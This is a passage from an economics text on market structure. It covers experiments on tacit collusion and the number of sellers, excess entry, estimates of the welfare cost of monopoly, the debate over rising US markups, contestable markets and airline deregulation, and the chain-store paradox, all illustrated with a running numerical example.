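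### Markets in the laboratory

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets demand and costs and so knows the competitive price. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2001), in *Two are Few and Four are Many*, ran Cournot markets with two, three, four or five human sellers, who faced the same rivals for 25 rounds. Pairs colluded to some extent, groups of three produced about what Cournot's model predicts, and groups of four or five never colluded and often produced more than predicted.

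Horstmann puts such results on a common scale, on which 0 is the price the one-shot model predicts and 1 is the monopoly price. The markets that Huck and colleagues ran with two, three, four and five sellers score 0.40, 0.03, 0.07 and −0.11, respectively. In the running example, a score of 0.40 would mean that two firms charge 52 instead of the predicted 46.7.

Two sellers do not behave as Bertrand predicted, either. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) reports experiments in which sellers of identical goods chose prices. Markets with two sellers scored 0.50, meaning that they kept about half of a markup that Bertrand predicted would vanish. Markets with four sellers scored 0.06, and markets with eight scored 0.01. Sellers who could talk to each other earned more at every market size. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li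 and Normann, 2018) compared Cournot markets of two, four and six sellers and found that the number of sellers made no significant difference once they could talk. Large numbers seem to protect much better against tacit collusion than against an outright cartel.

The evidence is less clear on whether four sellers compete more than three, a question regulators face when one of four mobile phone operators wants to buy another. Horstmann pooled ten earlier experiments and found that markets with two sellers were 26 to 35 percentage points more collusive than markets with three, but found no difference between three and four. Only three of those experiments had tested both three and four sellers, so he ran his own with 212 students and the differentiated products described above. Over 60 rounds, groups of two, three and four sellers who set prices charged about 46, 37 and 29 on average, compared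 with one-shot predictions of 25, 17 and 12.5. Even four sellers charged more than twice the predicted price. After he adjusted for the different predictions, the gap between three and four sellers was again not statistically significant.

The published version, *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018), finds instead that collusion falls with each step from two to three to four sellers, based on 368 participants in two experiments. The averages in the thesis already suggested this, so the earlier result probably reflects too little data more than a real similarity between three and four sellers.

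Most of these experiments are short, and people might learn to collude if they had more time. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran Cournot markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs slowly became collusive, as in an earlier experiment of the same length, but no group of four became permanently collusive. On average, the groups of four produced more than Cournot's model predicts.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, studied why the number of sellers matters. More sellers make coordination harder, but they also change how much each seller can gain from collusion and from cheating. The Friedman index measures these incentives by dividing what a firm gains by colluding instead of competing by the extra profit it could make by cheating on the others. In standard Cournot markets, the index is 0.89 for two firms and 0.64 for four.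 Hanaki and Masiliūnas designed markets in which a seller's profit depended on its rivals' average output instead of their total output. This kept the index at 0.64 and the payoffs from competing and colluding the same for two, three and four sellers. In these markets, average output and profit did not depend on the number of sellers, although the number had its usual effect when the same pool of participants was tested with the standard design.

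They conclude that competition authorities should look at incentives more than at the number of firms. But in a real market, one more firm selling the same product also changes the incentives, so counting firms remains a reasonable first step. Their result is more of a warning about cases where more firms enter without changing the incentives.

### When more firms cost more than they add

Each additional firm may lower prices slightly, but it may also have to build its own plant or office, which can cost more than the benefit of the lower prices. Mankiw and Whinston (1986) showed in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* that free entry tends to bring in too many firms when the firms sell the same product and a newcomer causes the existing ones to produce less. Part of the newcomer's profit then comes from customers it took from other firms, which is a gain for the newcomer but not for society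 as a whole.

Suppose each firm in the running example must pay 100 to set up and then competes as in Cournot's model. With n firms, each earns 6,400/(n + 1)² before this cost, so firms keep entering until there are seven, when each earns 100 and breaks even.

| Firms | Surplus before set-up costs | Set-up costs | Net surplus | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 100 | 2,300 | 800 |
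| 3 | 3,000 | 300 | 2,700 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 3,072 | 400 | 2,672 | 2,048 |
| 7 | 3,150 | 700 | 2,450 | 2,450 |

Net surplus is largest with three firms. A fourth would earn 256 before its set-up cost of 100, so it would enter. Buyers would gain 248, but the first three firms would together lose 432. Including the fourth firm's 256, the total gain would be only 72, which is less than the set-up cost. With seven firms, the market is only slightly more efficient than a monopoly, but buyers are best off because the firms keep no profit. Whether seven is too many depends on whether we count profits as much as buyers' gains.

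If the firms instead competed as in Bertrand's model, a second firm would expect a price of 20 and could not recover its 100, so it would stay out. The first firm would then have the market to itself and could charge 60. Fewer firms enter when they expect fiercer competition, so a market with few firms does not always have weak competition.

Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, extended Mankiw and Whinston's result to firms with limited increasing returns to scale. They also proved the reverse, that free entry always brings in too few firms, for markets in which newcomers lead existing firms to produce more. Free entry can also bring in too few firms when products vary, since a firm with a new kind of product may benefit buyers by more than it can charge them.

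The estimated waste from free entry is very large in American radio. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* (Berry and Waldfogel 1999) covers 135 metropolitan markets, where a new station mostly takes listeners from other stations. Ellison reports the paper's estimate that 649 stations would have been best for stations and advertisers together, compared with the actual 2,509. The smaller number would have cut fixed costs from $5.0 billion to $1.1 billion. Even a monopolist choosing the number of stations in each market would have produced a surplus of $7.4 billion, compared with $5.3 billion under free entry.

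Ellison notes that the model treats all listeners as the same product for advertisers, so the result is bound to be too many stations, and only the size of the excess is left to estimate. The model also leaves out the value of the programs to listeners, who pay nothing for them. The actual number of stations would have been right if listeners valued an hour of radio at about 13.5 cents, roughly three times what advertisers paid for it.

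## What monopoly costs society

The lone firm in the running example destroys 800 of a possible 3,200 in surplus. Economists have estimated the same loss for whole economies at anywhere from less than a tenth of 1 percent of national income to 13 percent of what large corporations produce. They disagree about how far prices exceed marginal cost, how strongly buyers react to prices, and what counts as a cost of monopoly.

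### The triangle formula

Suppose a good costs c to make, and buyers would take q units at that price. A firm raises the price by a fraction r, to c(1 + r). If the elasticity of demand is k, a price rise of 1 percent cuts sales by k percent, so the firm sells about krq fewer units. The first of the lost units was worth barely more than c to its buyer, and the last was worth c(1 + r). On average, each lost unit would have produced a gain of ½rc. The deadweight loss is therefore

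½ × rc × krq = ½ × k × r² × cq,

or half the elasticity times the squared markup times revenue at the competitive price. Economists call this area a Harberger triangle. In the running example the markup is 200 percent, the elasticity at the competitive price is ¼ and revenue there is 1,600, so the formula gives ½ × ¼ × 4 × 1,600 = 800, as before.

With an elasticity of 1 and a straight demand line, the formula gives these results, as percentages of competitive revenue:

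| Markup | Deadweight loss | Profit from the markup |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.125% | 4.75% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 20% | 2% | 16% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% |

Small markups cause tiny losses because they prevent few sales, and those sales would have been worth little more to buyers than the goods cost to produce.

### Harberger's estimate

Harberger (2009), in *Monopoly and Resource Allocation*, first published in 1954, applied the formula to American manufacturing. Marginal cost is hard to observe, so Harberger assumed that each industry's cost per unit is constant. This makes marginal cost equal to average cost, so he could estimate markups from profits alone. He used the profit rates of 73 industries from 1924 to 1928, when prices were stable and the book value of capital was probably close to its real value. He treated the average return of 10.4 percent as a normal cost of capital and anything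 above it as a markup.

*An Estimation of the "Welfare Losses" from Monopoly in the American Economy* (Kamerschen, 1964) repeats an illustration by the economist George Stigler. Makers of toilet preparations earned 30.4 percent on capital of $16 million, $3.2 million more than a normal return. Their sales were $20 million, so their costs were $16.8 million and their prices were 19 percent above cost. Under Harberger's assumption that every industry has an elasticity of 1, competition would have added $3.2 million of output, measured at cost, and the loss was ½ × 0.19 × $3.2 million, or $304,000.

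This was one of the most profitable industries, and most others were much closer to the average. For manufacturing as a whole, Harberger estimated the loss at $59 million a year, less than a tenth of 1 percent of national income. Removing patents and goodwill from the capital figures raised the estimate to $81 million. He then assumed that a third of manufacturing profits came from monopoly, a share he thought implausibly high, and assigned them to the most profitable industries first. The loss was still no more than a thirteenth of 1 percent of national income, or about $1.40 per person in early-1950s dollars. Harberger wrote that he was "amazed" by the result. Kamerschen thinks it had a profound influence on the profession, and cites a bank's 1963 survey in which 70 percent of academic economists called business monopoly a minor problem and 23 percent a major one.

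### Why later estimates were larger

Kamerschen took up two objections that Stigler had raised in 1956. Harberger's normal return was the average for manufacturing, so if manufacturers in general earned monopoly profits, he had counted some of those profits as part of the normal return. By comparison, corporations in manufacturing, trade, finance and mining together earned only 6.2 percent after tax.

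Stigler also questioned the assumption that demand has an elasticity of 1. At that elasticity, a higher price leaves revenue unchanged and saves the cost of the units no longer made, so a monopolist would always want to raise its price. Kamerschen estimated a separate elasticity for each industry, extended the data to the whole economy for 1956 to 1961, and put the loss from monopoly at about 6 percent of national income.

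Cowling and Mueller (1978), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly Power*, inferred the elasticity from the markup. A firm that maximizes profit raises its price until the elasticity equals the price divided by the gap between price and marginal cost. If we put this elasticity into the triangle formula, using the monopoly price and quantity as the base, the loss is half the firm's monopoly profit. In the running example, the firm's profit is 1,600 and the loss is 800. A small markup then no longer means a small loss relative to profit, because it implies that even a slight price increase drives away many buyers.

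Cowling and Mueller studied 734 large American firms from 1963 to 1966. They took 12 percent, the return on a diversified portfolio of shares, as the competitive return on capital, and counted only the firms that earned more. The deadweight loss came to 4 percent of the firms' output. The total rose to 13 percent when they added all advertising and used after-tax monopoly profits as a stand-in for what firms spend on winning monopoly privileges. Harberger's formula gave between 0.4 and 7 percent on the same data. Even 0.4 percent is four times Harberger's original estimate, largely because Cowling and Mueller used figures for single firms. Industry averages hide the highest markups, which matter most because the formula squares each markup.

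The inferred elasticity is the weakest part of this calculation. The economist Dean Worcester had argued that a firm with a small markup may have buyers who would keep buying at a much higher price, but keeps its price down because it fears new rivals, bad publicity or regulation. In that case the loss is small. Cowling and Mueller reply that this assumes there is no monopoly problem to begin with. Profit figures are consistent with both accounts, so only direct evidence on how buyers respond to prices could show which is right.

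The 13 percent also depends heavily on advertising. AT&T earned less than the competitive return, yet it has the second-largest loss to society on the list because it spent about $1 billion on advertising. Pautler (1982), in *A Review of the Economic Basis for Broad-Based Horizontal Merger Policy*, objects to treating all advertising as waste and adds that some high profits may be the reward for lower costs. Pautler also points out that the losses come to only 0.6 to 2.2 percent of gross national product, but that comparison divides the losses from 734 firms by the output of the whole economy, which assumes that no other firm had market power.

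### Why uneven markups do extra harm

Adding up the deadweight-loss triangles from separate markets can give the wrong total, because the harm from one markup depends on the others. Suppose 100 workers can each make one unit of good X or one unit of good Y, and buyers always spend half their money on each. The workers make 50 of each good whether both sell at cost or both sell at 50 percent above cost. The relative price is the same in both cases, and the extra money buyers pay becomes profit, which its owners spend on the same goods.

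Now suppose only X carries the 50 percent markup. Buyers spend equal amounts on both goods, so they take 40 units of X and 60 of Y. They would give up 1.5 units of Y for another unit of X, but moving a worker from Y to X reduces output of Y by only one unit. The economy therefore makes too much Y and too little X, which economists call misallocation. If we measure welfare by √(XY), it falls from 50 to about 49, a loss of 2 percent that the uniform markup did not cause.

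The loss grows when the goods are closer substitutes. If buyers cut their relative purchases of X by 5 percent, instead of 1 percent, for each 1 percent rise in its relative price, they buy only about 12 units of X, and the loss is about 7 percent by the corresponding measure of welfare. Two brands of the same product are usually closer substitutes than products from different industries, so differences in markup between firms in one industry can do more harm than the differences between industries that Harberger measured.

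A uniform markup was harmless only because the number of workers was fixed. If people can choose how much to work, it acts like a tax, since an hour's wage buys fewer goods. In *How Costly Are Markups?*, Edmond, Midrigan and Xu (2023) fit a model to US manufacturing data that includes this effect, misallocation and inefficient entry of new firms. They conclude that the costs can be large. In a 2019 draft, they attributed about three-quarters of the cost to the overall level of markups, one-quarter to misallocation and almost none to entry.

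In a 2020 paper on misallocation, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi estimated that removing markups would raise American productivity by about 15 percent, more than a hundred times Harberger's figure. They allowed for close substitutes and followed markups through chains of suppliers. They also used the markups of individual firms, so their result depends on how well economists can measure those markups.

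### Have American markups risen since 1980?

The most influential measurements come from *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which estimates that the average markup of listed American firms, weighted by sales, rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. Since the triangle formula squares the markup, a firm whose markup rose by that much would cause more than eight times the loss it did before. But the median markup did not change. The average rose because the highest markups became much higher and high-markup firms gained market share.

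Their method does not need marginal cost. Let θ be the percentage by which a firm's output grows when it spends 1 percent more on inputs it can easily adjust, such as materials and labor. The extra spending divided by the extra output is the marginal cost, so

price / marginal cost = θ × sales / spending on those inputs.

The monopolist in the running example has sales of 2,400 and costs of 800. Its cost per unit is constant, so θ is 1 and the formula gives 3. This is correct because the price of 60 is three times the marginal cost.

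Company accounts, however, report revenue but rarely the quantity of goods sold. If the monopolist spends another 1 percent, or 8, its output grows by 1 percent, but its revenue grows by only about 8, or a third of 1 percent, because the extra output lowers the price. A researcher who mistakes growth in revenue for growth in output would put θ at one-third and find a ratio of 1, as if the firm had no market power. Steve Bond and colleagues showed in 2021 that this mistake produces a ratio of 1 for any firm that maximizes profit. Maarten De Ridder, Basile Grassi and Giovanni Morzenti defend part of the method in a 2026 paper. They find that researchers cannot measure the average level of markups from accounts without prices, but can still estimate well how markups change over time.

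The main estimate by De Loecker and colleagues counts the cost of goods sold as the adjustable input and leaves out overhead, meaning selling, general and administrative expenses. If companies now spend more on software, research and marketing and less on making each unit, their markups can rise without any increase in profit. In the example market, seven firms that each paid 100 to enter charged 50 percent above marginal cost and only broke even. De Loecker and colleagues answer that the average profit rate rose from 1 to 8 percent, so overhead cannot account for the whole increase in markups.

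The most damaging criticism is that the code behind the estimates dropped 27 percent of the available observations, which the article did not mention. Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026) reported this in a comment with the same title as the original, *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. Most of the dropped observations lacked a separate figure for administrative expenses, which accounting rules don't require and the main calculation doesn't use. They included Ford, Delta and UPS in some years, and tended to have lower markups.

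With these observations restored, the average markup still reaches a similar level by 2016, but finance and insurance account for almost all of the increase. Their contribution is largely an accounting artifact, because the data include a lender's interest income in sales but usually exclude its interest payments from costs. The mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, has an estimated markup of 2,130 percent in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rises only from just under 30 percent in the mid-1980s to about 35 percent.

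De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that a few pharmaceutical firms with very low sales had distorted the new results. Benkard and colleagues then removed the whole pharmaceutical industry and got nearly the same results. Their argument is more convincing on this point, since an economy-wide rise in markups should not depend on which drug companies are in the sample.

Both sides find that sales have moved toward firms with high markups. This shift doesn't necessarily hurt buyers. Suppose customers leave a shop that pays 20 for a good and charges 22, and go to a chain that pays 12 and charges 20. The average markup rises from 10 percent toward 67 percent, but the customers save 2 on each unit. The shift can also reduce misallocation, because firms with high markups produce too little. Within existing firms, De Loecker and colleagues find rising markups, while Benkard and colleagues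 find falling ones once they exclude finance and insurance.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Mongey (2021) tried to weigh these effects against each other in *Quantifying Market Power and Business Dynamism in the Macroeconomy*. In their model, the shift toward more productive firms between 1980 and 2016 raised welfare, but increases in deadweight losses and overhead costs outweighed this gain and left welfare 9 percent lower. They fitted the model to a series of rising markups, so if markups rose less than the series shows, the welfare loss was probably smaller.

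Studies of single industries can use actual prices and estimate how buyers respond to them. Paul Grieco, Charles Murry and Ali Yurukoglu found that market power in the American car market fell between 1980 and 2018, even though prices rose, because cars improved so much. Hendrik Döpper and colleagues found that markups on consumer products rose from 2006 to 2019, mainly because marginal costs fell. *The Myth of Declining Competition* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, summarizes a review in which Carl Shapiro and Ali Yurukoglu note that concentration is lower or declining when researchers define markets narrowly, grouping only products that can replace each other. A national chain that opens a branch in a town with one shop makes the country's retail trade more concentrated but gives that town a second seller.

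Other economists still think market power has grown. Baker and Scott Morton argue that studies with very different methods, and so different weaknesses, support the same conclusion. De Loecker and Goldberg, in *The state of competition*, add that profit margins, concentration and share prices have all climbed, in Europe as well as in the United States. Profits and share prices do not depend on the disputed sample, so that evidence holds even if the 61 percent figure is wrong, but lower costs could also have raised both. As of 2026, the evidence that a growing group of firms has very high markups is much stronger than the evidence that competition has declined generally.

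### Slack and innovation

The triangle takes the firm's costs as given. A monopolist may also let its costs rise, because no rival will take its customers if it does. Harvey Leibenstein named this X-inefficiency in 1966. If slack raises the example firm's unit cost from 20 to 30, it sells 35 units at 65. The firm wastes 350 making those units, and society loses another 212.5 because the firm sells five fewer units, so the total loss rises from 800 to 1,362.5. The Minneapolis Fed's *New and Larger Costs of Monopoly and Tariffs*, an essay by James Schmitz, puts the inputs wasted this way at up to 20 to 30 percent of an industry's value added.

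The firm's owners would lose 375 in profit from the same slack, so they have good reason to prevent it if they can see it. Stigler objected that some apparent waste benefits managers and workers, for example by giving them an easier working day. The waste is then partly a transfer, though buyers still pay for it.

Over a longer period, monopoly's effect on innovation may matter more than any of these losses. If monopoly slowed growth from 2 percent a year to 1.9 percent, national income would be about 1 percent lower after ten years, roughly ten times Harberger's loss. But economists disagree about whether monopoly slows innovation or speeds it up.

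Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new process than a competitive firm does. Suppose an invention cuts the unit cost in the example from 20 to 10, and the inventor can patent it.

| | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of a monopolist with no possible rivals | 1,600 | 2,025 | 425 |
| Profit of one inventor among many competing firms | 0 | 800 | 800 |
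| Surplus if price always equals cost | 3,200 | 4,050 | 850 |

The competing inventor charges just under 20, takes the whole market of 80 units and earns 10 on each. The monopolist applies the invention to only 45 units, and part of its new profit replaces profit it already had. If the invention costs 600 to develop, the competing inventor will develop it and the monopolist won't, although society would gain 850.

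Joseph Schumpeter argued in 1942 that large firms with market power drive progress. If rivals can copy the invention at once, the price falls to 10 and the competing inventor earns nothing, while the monopolist still gains 425. A monopolist can also pay for research out of its profits when outside investors might refuse. Arrow's result also changes if a new firm might patent the process first. A monopolist that lost the patent would lose all its customers to the new firm, so the difference between winning and losing the patent is 2,025.

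Philippe Aghion and colleagues combined the two views in 2005. When firms have similar technology, competition cuts the profit they make without innovating, so they innovate to get ahead. But when one firm is far ahead, competition lowers the reward for catching up, and the others may stop trying. Aghion's team found that British firms patented most at intermediate levels of competition. Aamir Hashmi later found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data, so the British pattern doesn't hold everywhere. In the example, the answer depends mostly on how easily others can copy the invention and whether the monopolist fears losing its position.

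### The transfer from buyers to owners

Harberger left out the money that moves from buyers to owners, and deferred to his "more metaphysically inclined colleagues" on whether this transfer does harm. The transfer is usually much larger than the deadweight loss. With a markup of 10 percent and an elasticity of 1, it is 18 times as large.

If everybody owned shares in proportion to what they bought, the profit would return to the people who paid it. Villard (1957), in *The Social Cost of Corporate Monopoly Profits*, thought the transfer from buyers to owners unimportant because taxes took about half of corporate profits and firms retained much of the rest. But retained profits still belong to the shareholders and make their shares more valuable, and lower taxes leave owners with more. The transfer matters most when the buyers are poor and a few people own the firm.

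The owners may also live in a different country from the buyers. *A Global Perspective on the Incidence of Monopoly Distortions* (Ding, Lashkaripour and Lugovskyy, 2024) treats excess profits on traded goods as payments between countries, which cancel out for the world as a whole. If all the buyers in the example lived abroad, the monopoly would leave the firm's own country 1,600 better off than competition would, and that country's government would have little reason to break up the monopoly.

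## When the threat of entry disciplines a single seller

A monopolist that charges 60 for a good that costs 20 to make gives other firms a reason to sell the same good for less. In the early 1980s, the economists William Baumol, John Panzar and Robert Willig argued that this threat of entry can protect buyers even if no other firm enters. If other firms can enter and leave the market freely, a single seller has to keep its price as low as its costs allow, because any higher price would attract a rival. This is the strongest argument that good market outcomes do not require many sellers.

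### Hit-and-run entry

Suppose the firm in the running example must pay 700 a year to lease equipment, on top of 20 per unit. Two firms would each have to pay the 700, so the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more. At a price of 60 the firm still sells 40 units, and its profit falls to 1,600 − 700 = 900 a year.

An entrant, a firm that might join the market, can take this profit from the incumbent, the firm already there.

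1. The entrant sees that the incumbent earns 900 a year at a price of 60.
2. It leases the same equipment and charges 59. All the customers switch, and it earns 41 × 39 − 700 = 899 a year for as long as the incumbent still charges 60.
3. After a month, say, the incumbent cuts its price. The entrant ends its lease and leaves with a profit of about 75.

Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, calls this hit-and-run entry. The incumbent can prevent it only by leaving no profit for an entrant. A firm that sells Q units at a price of 100 − Q earns (80 − Q) × Q − 700, which falls to zero at Q = 70. The price is then 30, and the margin of 10 on 70 units exactly covers the 700. At 31 an entrant could still undercut the incumbent and make money, while at 29 any firm would make a loss. The threat of entry therefore pushes the price down to average cost.

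| | Price | Buyers' gain | Profit after fixed costs | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One firm, no threat of entry | 60 | 800 | 900 | 1,700 |
| Two firms that choose quantities | 46.7 | 1,422 | 22 | 1,444 |
| One firm, free entry and exit | 30 | 2,450 | 0 | 2,450 |
| One firm, price equal to marginal cost | 20 | 3,200 | −700 | 2,500 |

The threat of entry recovers 750 of the 800 in surplus that the monopoly price destroys. The remaining 50 is the surplus on ten units that buyers value at between 20 and 30. A price of 20 would recover that too, but somebody would have to cover the firm's loss of 700. If a second firm actually entered and the two competed as in Cournot's model, the second fixed cost would make total surplus lower than under monopoly.

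The threat of entry also discourages waste. If waste raised the incumbent's unit cost from 20 to 25, the incumbent would have to charge about 36 to break even, and an efficient entrant could undercut it.

Baumol obtained a stronger result for markets with two or more sellers: the threat of entry forces price to equal marginal cost. If the sellers charge more than that, an entrant can slightly undercut one of them and take all of its customers, plus a few from another seller. The margin on those extra customers makes the entrant more profitable than the seller it undercut. Two sellers are enough to bring price down to marginal cost, unlike in Cournot's model. The result requires that firms can cover their costs at that price. Baumol thought they usually could, because studies of real firms find that average cost is flat over some range of output.

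He concluded that high concentration and a lack of recent entry in an industry may be "signs of virtue, not of vice", as long as entry costs are negligible. Breaking up the incumbent would then only raise costs.

### What the theory requires

A contestable market is one that rivals can enter and leave without sunk cost, which is spending that they cannot recover by leaving. For hit-and-run entry to work, three things must be true:

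- Entrants can produce as cheaply as the incumbent, and buyers consider their product just as good.
- An entrant that leaves gets back everything it spent on entering, apart from normal wear on its equipment.
- The incumbent is slower to change its price than the entrant is to enter and make its sales. This is why Baumol lets entrants judge their prospects by the prices they see before they enter.

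The threat of entry can discipline a single seller even when entry is expensive. In the example, the 700 is no obstacle, because the incumbent pays it too and the entrant can end its lease at any time.

Baumol wrote that real markets are rarely, if ever, perfectly contestable, and offered the idea mainly as a benchmark. He also proved that the threat of entry can cause waste when demand grows and large plants cost less per unit than small ones. Suppose the incumbent builds one plant now and will add a small one later. A rival could copy the first plant and sell from it in both periods, so the incumbent cannot charge more for that plant's output than the plant costs. The additional customers in the later period must then pay the full cost of the small plant, which requires a high price. At that price, a newcomer can build a single large plant to serve everyone in the later period and undercut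 the incumbent, even though the first plant is still usable.

### A small sunk cost and a quick response

Stiglitz (1987), in *Technological Change, Sunk Costs, and Competition*, objects that even a tiny sunk cost can restore the monopoly price. Suppose an entrant must spend 9 on advertising, 1 percent of the monopolist's yearly profit, and the incumbent matches any lower price at once. The entrant would earn nothing and lose the 9, so it stays out, and the incumbent can keep charging 60. The same would happen if the advertising cost 0.01. If advertising were free, the entrant might come in, but it might also stay out because it would have nothing to gain.

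As with the set-up cost of 100 in Bertrand's model, the prospect of fierce competition keeps the second firm out. If the two firms would instead compete as in Cournot's model, the second would earn 11 a year after paying its fixed cost, so it could recover the 9 within a year and would enter. This would produce the table's two-firm outcome, which has the lowest total surplus of the four.

Defenders of the theory reply that incumbents take time to respond. Stiglitz analyzed this case as well. An entrant stays out if the profit it can make before the incumbent responds is no larger than its sunk cost. Ignoring interest, the condition is

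yearly profit at the incumbent's price × response time in years ≤ sunk cost.

With a sunk cost of 9, the incumbent in the example can charge the following prices without attracting entry:

| Time the incumbent takes to respond | Highest price that keeps entrants out |
|---|---|
| One year | 30.2 |
| One month | 31.9 |
| One week | 39.2 |
| Three and a half days or less | 60 |

So the theory can still hold with a small sunk cost if the incumbent reacts slowly enough. With a delay of a month, the price is still close to 30. The result depends on how large the sunk cost is compared with the profit an entrant can make during the delay.

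Stiglitz thinks firms can usually change prices much faster than they can change production. A firm can even warn entrants by promising in its sales contracts to match any lower offer. He adds that when entry costs are very low, an incumbent may prefer to share the market with the entrant at the monopoly price. Schwartz (1986) argues in *The Nature and Scope of Contestability Theory* that fast responses by incumbents make hit-and-run entry unprofitable even if exit is easy, and judges from the available evidence that incumbents do respond fast enough.

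Another defense is that entrants can sign contracts with customers before they spend much money. In the example, an entrant could offer buyers a year's supply at 31 and lease the equipment only after enough of them had signed. The incumbent could not then win them back by cutting its price. But finding customers and negotiating with them also costs money that the entrant cannot recover, and contracts can protect incumbents too. Stiglitz describes a market in which new customers arrive every year and sign lifetime contracts. There are many sellers, but only one finds it worth recruiting each year's newcomers, so everybody pays the monopoly price. Schwartz also doubts that the threat of long-term contracts would restrain a monopolist.

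A regulator could use the price of 30 as a target even if no entrant would enforce it. In *Contestability*, Baumol and Willig (1986) report that the theory had justified deregulation or antitrust immunity in some special situations and had supplied tools for regulating market power in others.

### American airlines after deregulation

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978. Supporters of the theory considered airlines a prime example of a contestable industry, because an airline can move a plane to another route or sell it. Many routes have only one or two carriers, so passengers would benefit greatly if the threat of entry alone kept fares down. Policymakers relied on that threat when airlines began to merge. In 1986 and 1987 the Department of Transportation approved eight major mergers, two of them against the advice of the Department of Justice.

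Morrison and Winston (1989), in *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System*, compared fares on 112 routes in 1983. They defined a potential rival as an airline that served both airports but not the route between them. They estimate that the average round-trip fare rises by $89, or 32 percent, when the number of carriers on a route falls from two to one. Losing a carrier on a route with more than two adds about $6, and losing a potential rival adds about $3. By these estimates, it would take more than thirty potential rivals to lower fares as much as a second carrier does. The $3 estimate is also so imprecise that potential rivals may have no effect on fares.

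Their survey of passengers' choices helps explain why. To travelers, a typical frequent-flier program was worth $32 per round trip, an airline's hub at one of the airports was worth $26, and its status as a major carrier was worth $16. A newcomer without these advantages would have to charge less for the same flight. The same economists had already rejected perfect contestability for airlines in *Empirical Implications and Tests of the Contestability Hypothesis* (1987).

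Hurdle, Johnson and colleagues (1989), in *Concentration, Potential Entry, and Performance in the Airline Industry*, studied 867 nonstop routes in 1985 and likewise rejected the hypothesis that all routes are perfectly contestable. But they explained fares best when they also counted potential entrants with no serious disadvantage in scale or in the range of routes they served. An earlier version of the study, cited by Morrison and Winston, estimated that a merger of the only two carriers on a route raises fares by 12 to 33 percent if there are no potential rivals. It estimated an increase of 4 to 12 percent when a merger leaves two carriers instead of three.

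Comparisons between routes can be misleading, however. If a route is cheap to serve for reasons that researchers cannot measure, it will have low fares and attract more carriers, even if the number of carriers has no effect on fares. Whinston and Collins (1990), in *Entry, Contestability, and Deregulated Airline Markets*, therefore looked at incumbents' share prices, using 24 routes that the low-fare airline People Express announced it would enter in 1984 and 1985. In a contestable market, incumbents earn only a normal return, so news of another entrant should not lower their value. But the average incumbent on an entered route lost between $3 million and $6 million in market value, about as much as it would have lost by flying its planes on that route empty for three to five months.

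Similarly, in the markets with suitable data, incumbents' average fares fell by about 35 percent in the year People Express entered, but hardly changed in markets it did not enter that year. The fall alone would not refute the theory, since People Express may simply have had lower costs. But Whinston and Collins argue that the incumbents' losses mean they had either earned more than a normal return before entry or had sunk costs that kept them on the route, neither of which occurs in a contestable market.

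In the year after the announcement, the incumbents increased the number of seats on the routes People Express entered by an average of 25 percent, compared with 11 percent a year at Newark, where most of the routes began or ended. Some industry observers believed the incumbents wanted to drive People Express out or discourage it from entering other routes.

Incumbent airlines seem to react more to a particular airline about to enter than to potential rivals in general. In 2008, Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson studied routes where Southwest Airlines served both airports but did not yet fly between them, and found that incumbents cut their fares before Southwest entered. This is evidence that potential competition can matter, but if these routes had been perfectly contestable all along, fares would already have equaled cost. Southwest's arrival at the second airport could then have lowered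 fares further only if Southwest was more efficient than the incumbents. *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats* (2025) finds no clear effect on prices, but finds that incumbents' changes in capacity after entry depend strongly on their wider networks.

### Sellers that change prices automatically

Software that tracks rivals' prices can shorten an incumbent's response from days to seconds. In the example, an incumbent that matches an entrant's price within a minute leaves the entrant less than 0.002 in profit, so any larger sunk cost protects the monopoly price of 60. Using software to set up faster doesn't help the entrant, because its profit depends on how long it can sell before the incumbent responds.

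Automated pricing removes the delay in the incumbent's response that hit-and-run entry depends on, and makes it easy to keep a promise to match any lower price. A market with one automated seller could therefore have a monopoly price even with many capable potential rivals. To enter profitably, a rival would need costs low enough to make money at the matched price, or a way to sell that the incumbent's software cannot observe, such as private contracts with large buyers.

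## How dominant firms keep rivals out

In the theory of contestable markets, the incumbent does not respond to an entrant until the entrant has made its sales. A real dominant firm can act earlier by threatening a price war, building a bigger plant than it needs, buying the rival while it is still small, or paying shops not to stock rival products. Threats require the least spending, but they work only if the entrant believes them.

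### The chain-store paradox

Suppose a chain store is the only seller in 20 towns, each with the demand and costs of the running example. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to pay 100 to open a competing shop. If the local firm stays out, the chain earns the monopoly profit of 1,600 there. If the local firm enters, the chain can share the market as in Cournot's model, and each firm earns 711 before the entry cost. The chain can also fight by charging 20, in which case neither firm earns anything and the local firm loses its 100.

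The chain seems to have good reason to fight the first entrant. It gives up 711 in that town, but earns an extra 889 in each later town where the fight deters a rival. If one fight deters all 19 later rivals, the chain earns 30,400, compared with about 14,200 from sharing all 20 towns.

In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten showed that this plan fails if everybody thinks it through. His argument, which *Reputation and Repeated Games* lays out, works backward from the last town, much as collusion unravels when firms know which period is the last. In the last town the chain has no later entrants to deter, so it will share, and the local firm enters whatever happened before. A fight in the nineteenth town would therefore cost 711 and change nothing in the twentieth. The same holds for every earlier town, so all 20 local firms enter.

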